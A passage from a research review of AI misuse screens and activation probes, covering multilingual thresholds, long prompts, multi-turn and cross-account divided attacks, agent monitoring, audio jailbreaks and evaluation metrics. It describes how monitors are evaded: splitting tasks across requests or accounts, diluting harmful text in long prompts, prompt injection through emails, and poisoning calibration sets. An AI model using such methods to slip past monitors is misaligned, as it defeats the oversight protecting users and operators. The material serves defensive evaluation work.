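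That assumption may be weakest for some of the most dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. In their own tests, the prompts that were unexpectedly hard in particular languages were often about physical harms such as theft and weapons. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, HaloGuard and CREST all read text instead of a target model's activations, so they provide little evidence about probes. A useful experiment would be to train a probe only on English, test it on requests from native speakers, and compare it with a multilingual classifier and an English screen that uses translation, all at the same false alarm rate.

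A filter that detects topics may transfer between languages more easily than one that detects harm. In Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy at identifying a text's topic hardly changed between languages, but accuracy at judging toxicity fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai on human translations. A cascade that first screens for any mention of biology might therefore lose less accuracy outside English than one that first screens for harm, although its second screen would still have to make the harder judgement of whether a text is harmful.

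**Separate thresholds** for each language are the remedy that takes the least compute to run. Du and colleagues used them to restore accuracy on accepted answers to 93.7% with 50 labelled examples per language, and to 94.9% with 500. But the models then accepted fewer answers, 60% in Tamil compared with 85% in English. A cascade that escalated the rest would send 40% of Tamil requests to the more compute-intensive screen, compared with 15% of English requests.

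Calibrating for a very low false alarm rate takes far more data. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 500 harmless texts would probably contain no false alarms, and a sample of 20,000 would be expected to contain ten. Live traffic can supply these texts, because nearly all of it is harmless. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) calibrates detectors of hidden marks in AI-written text this way, setting each language's threshold so that only a chosen share of unmarked texts score above it. For a screen, this method controls false alarms but does not measure how many harmful requests the screen misses.

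The system also has to decide which language a message is in. An attacker could add a few paragraphs in the language with the highest threshold, so applying the lowest threshold among the languages present would be safer. People who mix languages for ordinary reasons would then get more false alarms.

### Languages without an adequate test

An adequate test needs enough harmful requests and enough harmless look-alikes, both from native speakers. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and each had 100 test cases, the best and worst results would differ by about nine percentage points through chance. A test needs about 200 cases per language to detect reliably that one language is ten points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect a five-point difference. It needs that many harmful cases and that many harmless ones.

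By this standard, most languages have no adequate test for requests to a chatbot. In UbuntuGuard, Nyanja has 39 items, Luganda 74, Igbo 98 and Yoruba 144. Only Swahili, with 435, could have 200 of each kind, and its items are machine translations. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka because almost none of its translations were usable. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but the two multilingual benchmarks in its evaluation cover at most 57 between them, so at least 62 have no result on either. Even Polish, which has far more text available, had significant gaps in its safety resources, according to *PL-Guard* (2025).

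Hate speech is better covered. HateCheck spans 11 languages, and Sabadin and colleagues also point to AfriHate, which has labels from native speakers in 15 African languages. But a screen that detects insults in Hausa may not detect a disguised request for a pathogen. Very few tests of any kind cover romanised or mixed-language text.

Screening for weapons requests is especially hard to measure in each language. Zhang and colleagues used prompts covering 18 kinds of harm, with only about 18 prompts for each kind in each language. A proper test would need people who know both the language and the science, and publishing it would be unsafe. Testing 800 harmful and 800 harmless requests in each of 100 languages would also take 160,000 items, so operators will probably have to start with the languages their users write in most and those that attackers have already tried.

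## What is missed when the screen judges one message at a time?

A screen that judges each message separately can miss a few harmful lines in a very long document. It can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation, or a harmful task that someone has divided into harmless-looking requests. In one test, a simple probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts. In another, a standard screen caught only about a fifth of the cyberattacks divided among several accounts. Newer probes handle long documents much better. Divided tasks are harder because the screen has to track earlier messages and sometimes compare different people's conversations.

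### A harmful passage in a long document

The most detailed study of long text is from Google DeepMind. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests by reading a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes each request. Their training data contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns.

The test included far longer prompts, in which the researchers surrounded a coding question or an attack with the contents of software projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, about as long as several novels. The harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last project. Training on text this long was 22 times as expensive, so the researchers looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

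A probe scores every token and then has to combine the scores. The simplest way is to average them:

score = (s1 + s2 + … + sn) ÷ n

A ten-token harmful passage makes up half of a 20-token prompt but only a thousandth of a 10,000-token one, so the harmless text drowns it out. An attention probe tries to prevent this by learning a second number, a, which sets how much each token counts:

score = sum of (exp(a) × s) ÷ sum of exp(a)

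This softmax weighting helps, but every harmless token still has some weight, and enough of them can outweigh the passage. MultiMax avoids the problem by using only the highest-scoring token:

score = highest s in the text

The full version computes several sets of scores and adds up the highest from each. A rolling-window probe is a compromise. It takes the attention-weighted average of every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

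score = highest value, over all ten-token windows, of [sum of (exp(a) × s) ÷ sum of exp(a)]

Suppose harmless tokens each score −1, the ten tokens of a harmful passage each score 6, and the probe flags any total above zero. Let a be 0 for harmless tokens and 5 for harmful ones, so each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. In the last column, all the text is harmless, but one odd token scores 8.

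| Method | Harmful passage in 20 tokens | Harmful passage in 10,000 tokens | One odd token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | −0.99 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 5.95 | −0.09 | −1.0 |
| MultiMax | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Rolling window | 6 | 6 | −0.1 |

MultiMax finds a harmful passage however long the text is, but a single odd token can trigger a false alarm, and longer text contains more odd tokens. The rolling window usually raises an alarm only when several suspicious tokens are close together, but a single odd token with a high attention weight can dominate its window and still trigger a false alarm.

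### How the probes did on each kind of data

Kramár and colleagues chose a rolling-window probe for their further experiments. The table compares it with the other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a screen.

| | Average | Attention | MultiMax | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
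| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks, as one would expect from dilution. The paper instead attributes the probe's weakness to over-triggering on long text. That can happen in principle, if one harmless token gets an enormous weight, but it doesn't match these results. MultiMax did over-trigger, flagging 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 sets of scores flagged 82%.

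An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. The selected probe came close to these rates without the extra compute needed to train on long prompts.

These rates also depend on how the researchers weighted false alarms against misses. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. In an earlier version, they counted false alarms 50 times as heavily, and the selected probe flagged only 0.4% of long harmless prompts but missed 10% of long attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones.

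The long prompts were artificial, and each contained a complete harmful request in one place. The study did not test requests whose details are scattered over hundreds of pages, as they might be in a real document. A ten-token window cannot combine clues that far apart unless the target model has already connected them in its activations.

Multi-turn attacks remained difficult for every design to detect, perhaps because the training data contained so few. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks as the selected probe but flagged more harmless conversations. The difference in false alarms is uncertain because the percentages imply that the test had only 61 harmless conversations, of which Flash flagged 12 and the probe seven.

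Google's cascade, which consults Flash only when the probe is uncertain, had the lowest overall error. The paper's main results say 8% of cases were sent to Flash, but an appendix says about 3%. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse because the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong. The error bars overlap considerably, so the cascade's advantage over Flash alone may not be real.

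### Keeping a running judgement

A conversation can become dangerous without any single message crossing the threshold. One simple remedy is a running score that fades over time. For example, the screen could multiply the old total by 0.8 and add the score of each new message. Four messages that each score 0.3 would then give totals of 0.3, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89, and a screen with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the fourth. But a nurse who asks a series of mildly suspicious questions about overdoses would get the same totals. Remembering earlier messages helps only if the screen can also distinguish a harmful series from a long conversation about a sensitive subject.

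*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed so far, and whether its refusals are softening. It also argues for measuring how quickly a screen detects an attack as well as whether it does.

An operator still has to choose the threshold, and *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The operator collects n attack conversations and marks where each first produces an unsafe answer. The method then picks the most lenient threshold that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of them in time, where γ is the share of attacks the operator wants to stop. With 60 conversations and a target of 95%, 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, so the threshold must stop at least 58. A new attack from the same mix then has at least a 95% chance of being stopped in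 time.

The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, because a poor score causes more false alarms instead of more misses. But it is useless with too few examples. With 15 example conversations, a 95% guarantee requires stopping 15.2 of them, so the system can only comply by ending every conversation. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 examples, and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999.

The condition about the mix of attacks matters more in practice. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all, and real attackers would look for the exceptions.

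Their tests also suggest that showing a screen more of the conversation does not always help. With thresholds set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, they measured how many attacks succeeded:

| Screen | Prompts written by people | Prompts written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, latest turn only | 41% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 3, with earlier turns | 37% | 61% |
| Qwen3Guard | 31% | 35% |
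| Best Conf-Guard combination | 20% | 10% |

Adding the earlier turns made Llama Guard slightly better on one set and much worse on the other. Conf-Guard improved because it added a measure of how much each turn differed from ordinary harmless messages. Most of its scores were still based only on the latest turn, so these results don't show how well it would detect a task whose individual steps all look normal. A 5% false alarm rate is also far too high for a general chat service.

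### Tasks divided into harmless-looking requests

Someone who wants help with a harmful task can ask for it in pieces. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues created DecomposedHarm, a test that splits harmful tasks into 3 to 13 requests. They also proposed sequential monitors, screens that reread the conversation as each request arrives and judge the requests together.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) turned these tasks into full conversations with an agent, which is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as email or a web browser. The benchmark also includes prompt injection attacks, in which the user is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email.

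A screen's first flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent decides to send a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. The table shows results for a Gemma 4 model acting as the screen, with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

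| What the screen judges | Divided tasks caught | Timely | Injections caught | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest action, seen alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Combined purpose, seeing everything so far | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | none |
| Agent's latest action, seeing everything so far | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracts chosen from everything so far | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

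Showing the screen the earlier messages clearly helped with divided tasks. But the screen that judged the combined purpose could barely distinguish successful injections from those the agent had refused, because both contained the harmful instruction and only the agent's behaviour differed. Asking the screen about the agent's action fixed this and barely worsened results on divided tasks.

The low timeliness figures for divided tasks look worse than they are. Most untimely flags were early, and the screen that judged the combined purpose often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, when blocking would have prevented the harm. Other early flags are harder to defend, since some fell on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. However, the researchers chose thresholds using the test data, which raised the timeliness figures for divided tasks by about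 12 points on average.

Screens also flagged many conversations in which the agent had already refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most models that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of the conversations. These flags add to human reviewers' work without preventing any harm.

The test has weaknesses. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. Language models also labelled where harm began in the divided tasks, and in a check of 40 conversations, two models chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them.

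### Checking agents while they work

An agent needs more checks than a chatbot. The screen has to check each tool's output, which may contain an attacker's instructions, and judge each action before the system carries it out. A single task may involve hundreds of these steps, so screening them with a separate language model is expensive and slow.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent probe built by Reflection AI. The probe keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates it at every token, so each score reflects the earlier conversation. The computation per token stays the same however long the conversation becomes.

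The training data consisted of about 52,000 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on these chunk labels scored 0.90 at locating harmful requests, compared with 0.64 for the same design trained with one label per conversation. The probe trained with one label per conversation was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, so a good score on whole conversations is weak evidence that a probe can find the harmful part.

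With thresholds set to flag about 5% of harmless conversations, the finished probe caught 93% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 73%. At a 1% target, the probe caught only 65%. The 5% setting produced fewer false alarms on ordinary work, where the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens.

Timing matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can do irreversible harm, such as deleting files, before a late flag comes. At the 5% setting, the first flag came by the end of the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful conversations. It came later in 28% and never came in 6%.

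Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against the unprotected model. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.3% to 0.6%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. Because the attacker had never faced the probe, the test doesn't measure how well the probe resists someone who adapts to it.

When the probe shared the target's hardware and there were 64 simultaneous users, it also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

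### Attacks divided among accounts

A screen that checks the whole conversation still fails if the attacker starts a new conversation for each step. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who combines a weak model that refuses nothing with a strong model that refuses dangerous requests. The attacker asks the strong model only harmless-looking questions. The study found that this gave the attacker more help than earlier attack methods and went undetected by screens that judge one prompt at a time.

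In a real campaign against about thirty targets, which Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers used software to split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions (cited in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*).

Brown and colleagues built their own version of the divided attack to test defences. One weak model could solve none of a set of hard security exercises on its own, but it solved 37–40% of them by giving disguised pieces of the exercises to a stronger model. A standard screen caught essentially all attacks split up within one conversation, but only 20% of those split across accounts.

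Their defence looks for related requests from different accounts:

1. A standard screen scores each request.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the group of earlier requests it most resembles.
3. If a request is suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack.

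Most requests never reached the last step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system detected 81–87% of attacks while blocking 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard screen detected 75% at a similar false alarm rate. When the ratio was 100 to one, the system detected 66% of attacks and the standard screen 55%, with 1.5% of harmless conversations blocked.

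An attack counts as detected in these figures if the system blocks any one of its requests, even if the attacker has already finished most of the work. This counting rule may partly explain why the standard screen does much better here than in the earlier test.

The traffic also contained far more attacks than a real service would. One example in the study has 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. Blocking 1.5% of the harmless ones would affect about 400 conversations, more than the number of harmful ones. The advantage over a standard screen shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large service would have much more harmless traffic than the study did.

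Six red-teamers who fully understood how the system worked spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack among several groups, so Brown and colleagues made the system search several related groups at once. The system also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers kept trying variations of the same technique under different accounts.

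### What cross-account screening costs in privacy

To connect separate accounts, a company has to keep information about conversations that looked harmless at the time. Converting the text into numbers does not remove the privacy problem, because the numbers are useful only if they show what the text was about. In the last step, a language model, and perhaps later a person, must also read several customers' messages together. Pramod and colleagues describe any such monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

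Blocking a person's request partly because strangers sent similar ones may also be unfair. A student working through a popular security exercise could be grouped with an attacker using the same tools, and would have no way of knowing why the request failed.

Brown and colleagues measured detection, false alarms and delay, but their results don't show how much privacy users would lose for a given level of protection. To limit the loss, an operator could keep only requests above a certain suspicion score, delete them after a few days, or compare accounts only within one organisation. Each limit would also help some attackers, such as those who work slowly or use accounts at several organisations. A useful experiment would replay the same attacks with records kept for an hour, a day, a week and a month, and with different shares of the traffic stored. If most of the benefit came from one day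 of suspicious requests, operators would have little reason to keep everything for a month, as Anthropic began doing with its most capable models in June 2026.

Even complete records would not reveal an attack split among several companies. Detecting such an attack would require companies to share information about their users, which raises the same privacy problem on a larger scale.

### Images and audio

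The original SelfDefend could not check speech. Transcribing recordings and screening the transcripts would solve only part of this problem, as the survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) shows. Some tests convert written jailbreaks into speech, and a transcript should preserve most of what matters in them. Others change the pitch, speed, accent or emotional tone, which a transcript leaves out.

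A screen that reads activations might do better. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that when audio jailbreaks succeeded, the models' middle layers still contained information about the risk. The later layers failed to turn it into a refusal, as with many written jailbreaks.

AEGIS uses a detector in the middle layers to switch on small added components that make the later layers refuse. Across six models and three sets of attacks, it cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, with only a slight increase in refusals of harmless requests. Most of these attacks already failed without the defence.

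A screen also has to judge pictures and text together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless question can be dangerous in combination. For example, "How do I make this?" means something different beside a picture of a bomb than beside a picture of a cake. The Google and Reflection AI experiments used only text. Researchers could test how well such probes carry over to images by presenting each request as plain text, as text inside a picture, and as a picture with a short question, then comparing the misses at the same false alarm rate.

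## How can a screen be tested before it is relied on?

An operator can measure false alarms quite precisely before launch by running the screen on a few hundred thousand ordinary messages. Misses are harder to measure, because a test can only count how many known attacks the screen catches. Many published tests measure even false alarms poorly, because they use too few harmless messages or messages unlike those real users send.

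### The steps of a sound test

1. Write down what the screen should block, and have several people label the same examples. If they often disagree, the rules need more work before anyone can measure errors against them.
2. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 0.05%.
3. Set the threshold on harmless messages that resemble the service's own traffic. With 200,000 messages and a limit of 0.05%, this means finding the score that only the top 100 exceed.
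4. Keep that threshold, then measure false alarms on fresh harmless messages and detection on attacks that nobody used to build or tune the screen.

How well a screen appears to perform depends heavily on which harmless messages are used to set its threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four older open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions. With these thresholds, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages from real chatbot users, depending on the model. On Llama 2, it flagged almost a quarter of them, and its average detection was 97%. Setting the threshold on real messages brought false alarms back to about 5%, but average detection on Llama 2 fell to 57%.

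Disguised requests cause a similar problem. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), researchers set a probe's threshold on plainly worded harmless prompts, and the probe flagged 79% of the jailbreaks that models had answered. But monitors did no better than the models' own refusals when the researchers compared them at the same false alarm rate on reworded prompts. The probe may have been partly detecting the disguise rather than the harm.

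A threshold can also stop working when a developer updates the target model, because the update changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% false alarm rate, unchanged through 16 public model updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so testing the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

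An operator can fix this by rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts after each update and resetting the threshold, which restored the false alarm rate without any new labels. But the stored set needs protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold rose above the scores of nearly all harmful prompts, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of them.

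### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, a screen that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones is 99.95% accurate, while a screen that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate.

F1 avoids this absurdity by ignoring harmless messages that the screen correctly lets through:

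F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

But F1 depends on how many harmful messages the test contains, and most tests contain far more than real traffic does. Here are two imaginary screens:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 0.05% | 5% |
| F1 on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests | 97 | 97 |
| False alarms in 10 million requests | 5,000 | 500,000 |

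A developer comparing F1 scores would see no difference between them, but few services could use Screen B to block requests.

A screen with a high F1 score can still miss many harmful answers when it is allowed few false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper by the developers of a screen of that name, reports that a model called GLM had the second-highest F1 on answers, at 81.3%. With its threshold set to flag no more than 5% of safe answers, GLM caught only 48.3% of harmful ones. At the same limit, a screen called Shieldstral caught 65.7%, and the developers' own screen caught 93.2%.

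Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Although MTK had a high average AUROC of 0.96 on Llama 3, it caught 74% of attacks with false alarms limited to 5%, and 17% with false alarms limited to 1%. None of the internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught more than 42% of attacks on average at the 1% limit.

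The useful figure is the share of attacks caught at a fixed false alarm rate, preferably at several rates. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this for 105 harmful requests that the target model had answered, the ones a screen most needs to catch. The researchers used WildChat to set the false alarm rates and compared an existing screen with a version they fine-tuned.

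| False alarm rate | Existing screen catches | Fine-tuned version catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 81% |
| 1% | 24% | 89% |
| 5% | 62% | 96% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |

The existing screen looks mediocre but usable at a 10% false alarm rate, though it catches no jailbreaks at 0.1%, which is still twice the rate at which Anthropic's production screen flags requests.

Averages over many kinds of attack can also hide an almost complete failure on one of them. On Llama 3, MTK caught only 0.2% of attacks that append a computed string of characters, even at a 5% false alarm rate. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of the same attacks at a 5.4% false alarm rate and 100% at 7.6%. A small change in the threshold can therefore determine whether a screen stops a whole class of attack.

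### Screens that are too sure of themselves

Some screens perform badly at low false alarm rates because their wrong answers get the same extreme scores as their correct ones. Raising the threshold then removes correct flags along with false alarms.

Reasoning before a verdict seems to make a screen miss more harmful text when false alarms must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning first generally improved accuracy. But with a 1% limit on false alarms, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful text when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first. In one example, a model gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Combining the scores from both methods kept much of the benefit of each.

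*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case: 99.8% of a reasoning screen's scores were practically zero or one. With a 1% limit, the screen kept only about a tenth of its detection. An operator planning to use a reasoning screen as the last stage of a cascade should check whether it has a usable threshold.

A screen is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Researchers usually measure this by grouping messages with similar scores and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. If a screen is 90% confident about a group of verdicts but only 70% of them are correct, the gap is 20 points. In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that screening models tended to be overconfident and were poorly calibrated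 under attack.

Developers can often reduce the gap by rescaling the scores. In the 2026 study, one adjustment cut it from 4.3% to 1.5% for a screen that did not reason. But rescaling does not change how the screen ranks messages, so it cannot help the screen catch more attacks at a given false alarm rate.

Good calibration on a test set also does not carry over to live traffic. If half the test messages are harmful, a score of 0.8 means a message is four times as likely to be harmful as harmless. If only one live message in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of harm of about 0.004%. An operator who wants to weigh the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm first has to correct the score for the rate of harmful messages in live traffic.

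### How many test messages are enough?

Finding no false alarms in a test does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent harmless messages is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a test with no false alarms shows only that the rate is probably below that value:

| Harmless messages, none flagged | The rate is probably below |
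|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 805 | 0.37% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% |

Estimating the rate takes many more messages than putting a ceiling on it. For a margin of error d and 95% confidence, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value (p = 0.0005, d = 0.0001) takes about 192,000 messages. Only about 96 of them would be false alarms, and this small number limits the precision.

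Public tests are too small to show whether a service would flag one ordinary request in 2,000 or one in 200. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and OKTest has 300. They are still useful for finding the kinds of harmless request that a screen blocks.

Recent academic defences still rely on such tests. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that adjusts a model's activations while it writes. The researchers measured unnecessary refusals on XSTest and OKTest, and tested the defence against 650 attack prompts. With it, Qwen2.5 refused none of the 300 OKTest prompts, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 1% on similar prompts. Llama 3.1 refused three of the 250 XSTest prompts, but the settings used also performed best in several of the paper's comparisons on XSTest, so the result may partly reflect tuning to those prompts. The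 researchers left adaptive attacks to future work.

Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe on 805 everyday instructions from a collection called AlpacaEval and 775 harmless prompts that look suspicious. This is better, but still too few to measure a rate well below 1%. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caused refusals on 83% of the everyday instructions, whereas in the SelfDefend study it flagged 1.4% of what appears to be the same collection. A gap that large suggests a mistake in how one team ran the screen or graded its output. Including a familiar screen in every test would help researchers notice such mistakes.

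Attack sets also need to be large. If a screen catches 95 of 100 attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Near-copies of the same attack add little information. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one published set repeated a single harmful request with different strings of characters attached, so they built a replacement with 850 different requests.

It also helps to compare two systems prompt by prompt. On Qwen3 14B, TERM blocked 15.85% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but let through another 8.62% that the model had previously blocked. The average improved, but an operator would want to know what the newly successful attacks had in common.

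### Running the screen without acting on it

Shadow deployment runs the screen on real user messages, which avoids the problem of testing it on unrealistic harmless ones. The system does not act on the screen's verdicts, so mistakes do not affect anyone. Cunningham and colleagues did this for Anthropic's probe-based system in December 2025.

If the operator stores the scores, it can later calculate how many messages any other threshold would have flagged. Reviewers can also estimate the false alarm rate by checking a random sample of flagged messages. If the screen flags 0.05% of traffic and 98% of the sampled flags are wrong, the false alarm rate is about 0.049%.

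The share of traffic a screen flags is almost no guide to how many harmful requests it misses. Suppose two screens each check 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and each raises about 5,000 false alarms. If one catches 95 of the harmful requests and the other catches 10, they will produce about 5,095 and 5,010 flags. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 70 by chance, so nobody could reliably use the totals to tell the two screens apart.

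Shadow deployment also cannot test how people react. Attackers have no reason to change their methods, because the screen never blocks them.

### Estimating what the screen misses

Developers can measure how often a screen misses harmful requests by sending such requests to the live system from test accounts and counting how many it flags. If they send 300 and the screen flags them all, its miss rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%.

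Planted requests test the whole system as well as the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system from end to end. A screen cannot flag part of a message that it never receives, however well it did in the laboratory. Repeating the planted tests after every software change would catch some of these bugs. The tests provide little information about techniques that nobody on the testing team has thought of.

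Another approach is to audit messages that the screen let through. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of a mental health chatbot in which clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how the automated systems had judged them. Finding no failures in a sample of this size would put the failure rate below about 0.5% of all conversations.

That may be informative for a service where many people are in distress, but it is almost useless for weapons requests. In a service with 10 million conversations, 0.5% is 50,000 conversations. If the screen had missed five harmful ones, a random sample of 600 would have about a 0.03% chance of including any of them.

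Auditors can improve their chances of finding missed harmful messages by sampling more heavily where misses seem likely. Suppose 10,000 messages scored just below the threshold, and reviewers find three harmful ones in a random sample of 1,000, which suggests about 30 misses in that group. If they also check 1,000 of the remaining 10 million messages and find nothing, there could still be up to 30,000 misses among those 10 million. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used a similar method to check an automated scanner, sampling both flagged and unflagged records. The researchers struggled to find their target of 100 confirmed violations, so their estimates of the scanner's detection rate were imprecise.

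A second detector can narrow the search for cases that the screen missed. In the mental health study, a language model reviewed conversations several times, and psychologists examined those that it had flagged at least once but the live classifier had not. This method cannot find cases that both systems miss, so the second detector should be as different from the first as possible.

### Who grades the answers?

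Testing a whole defence also means determining whether an answer that got through was harmful. Researchers usually leave this to another language model or classifier, called a judge, which also makes mistakes.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 answers. A specialised classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it marked harmful were not. Three general chat models usually made fewer such mistakes, but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. If a judge finds only 6% of harmful answers, a defence that lets through 10% of attacks would appear to let through less than 1%.

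Judges do even worse on some attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and by the paper's counts they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, but 22% fits its report that most ratings were at the harmless end of the scale. Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average.

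When a judge wrongly marks harmless answers as harmful, the error most exaggerates the success of attacks that make many attempts. If this happens with one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will appear to succeed about ten times without obtaining anything dangerous.

Judge errors also matter more as defences improve. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If 30% of attacks really succeed, it will report 33.5%, which is close enough for many purposes. If 0.1% succeed, it will report 5.1%, and nearly all of the reported successes will be false. Human reviewers should therefore check every attack that appears to beat a strong screen, which is feasible because there are few of them. They should also check a sample of the attacks that appear to fail, since correcting only for false successes can make a defence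 look safer than it is.

Researchers also need to agree on what they are grading. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Anthropic's graders looked for specific details that a model without safeguards would provide, which is closer to measuring real danger. But in tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the screen flagged the answer at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate, because some harmful text could have reached the user before the flag.

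### Independent testing and a shared benchmark

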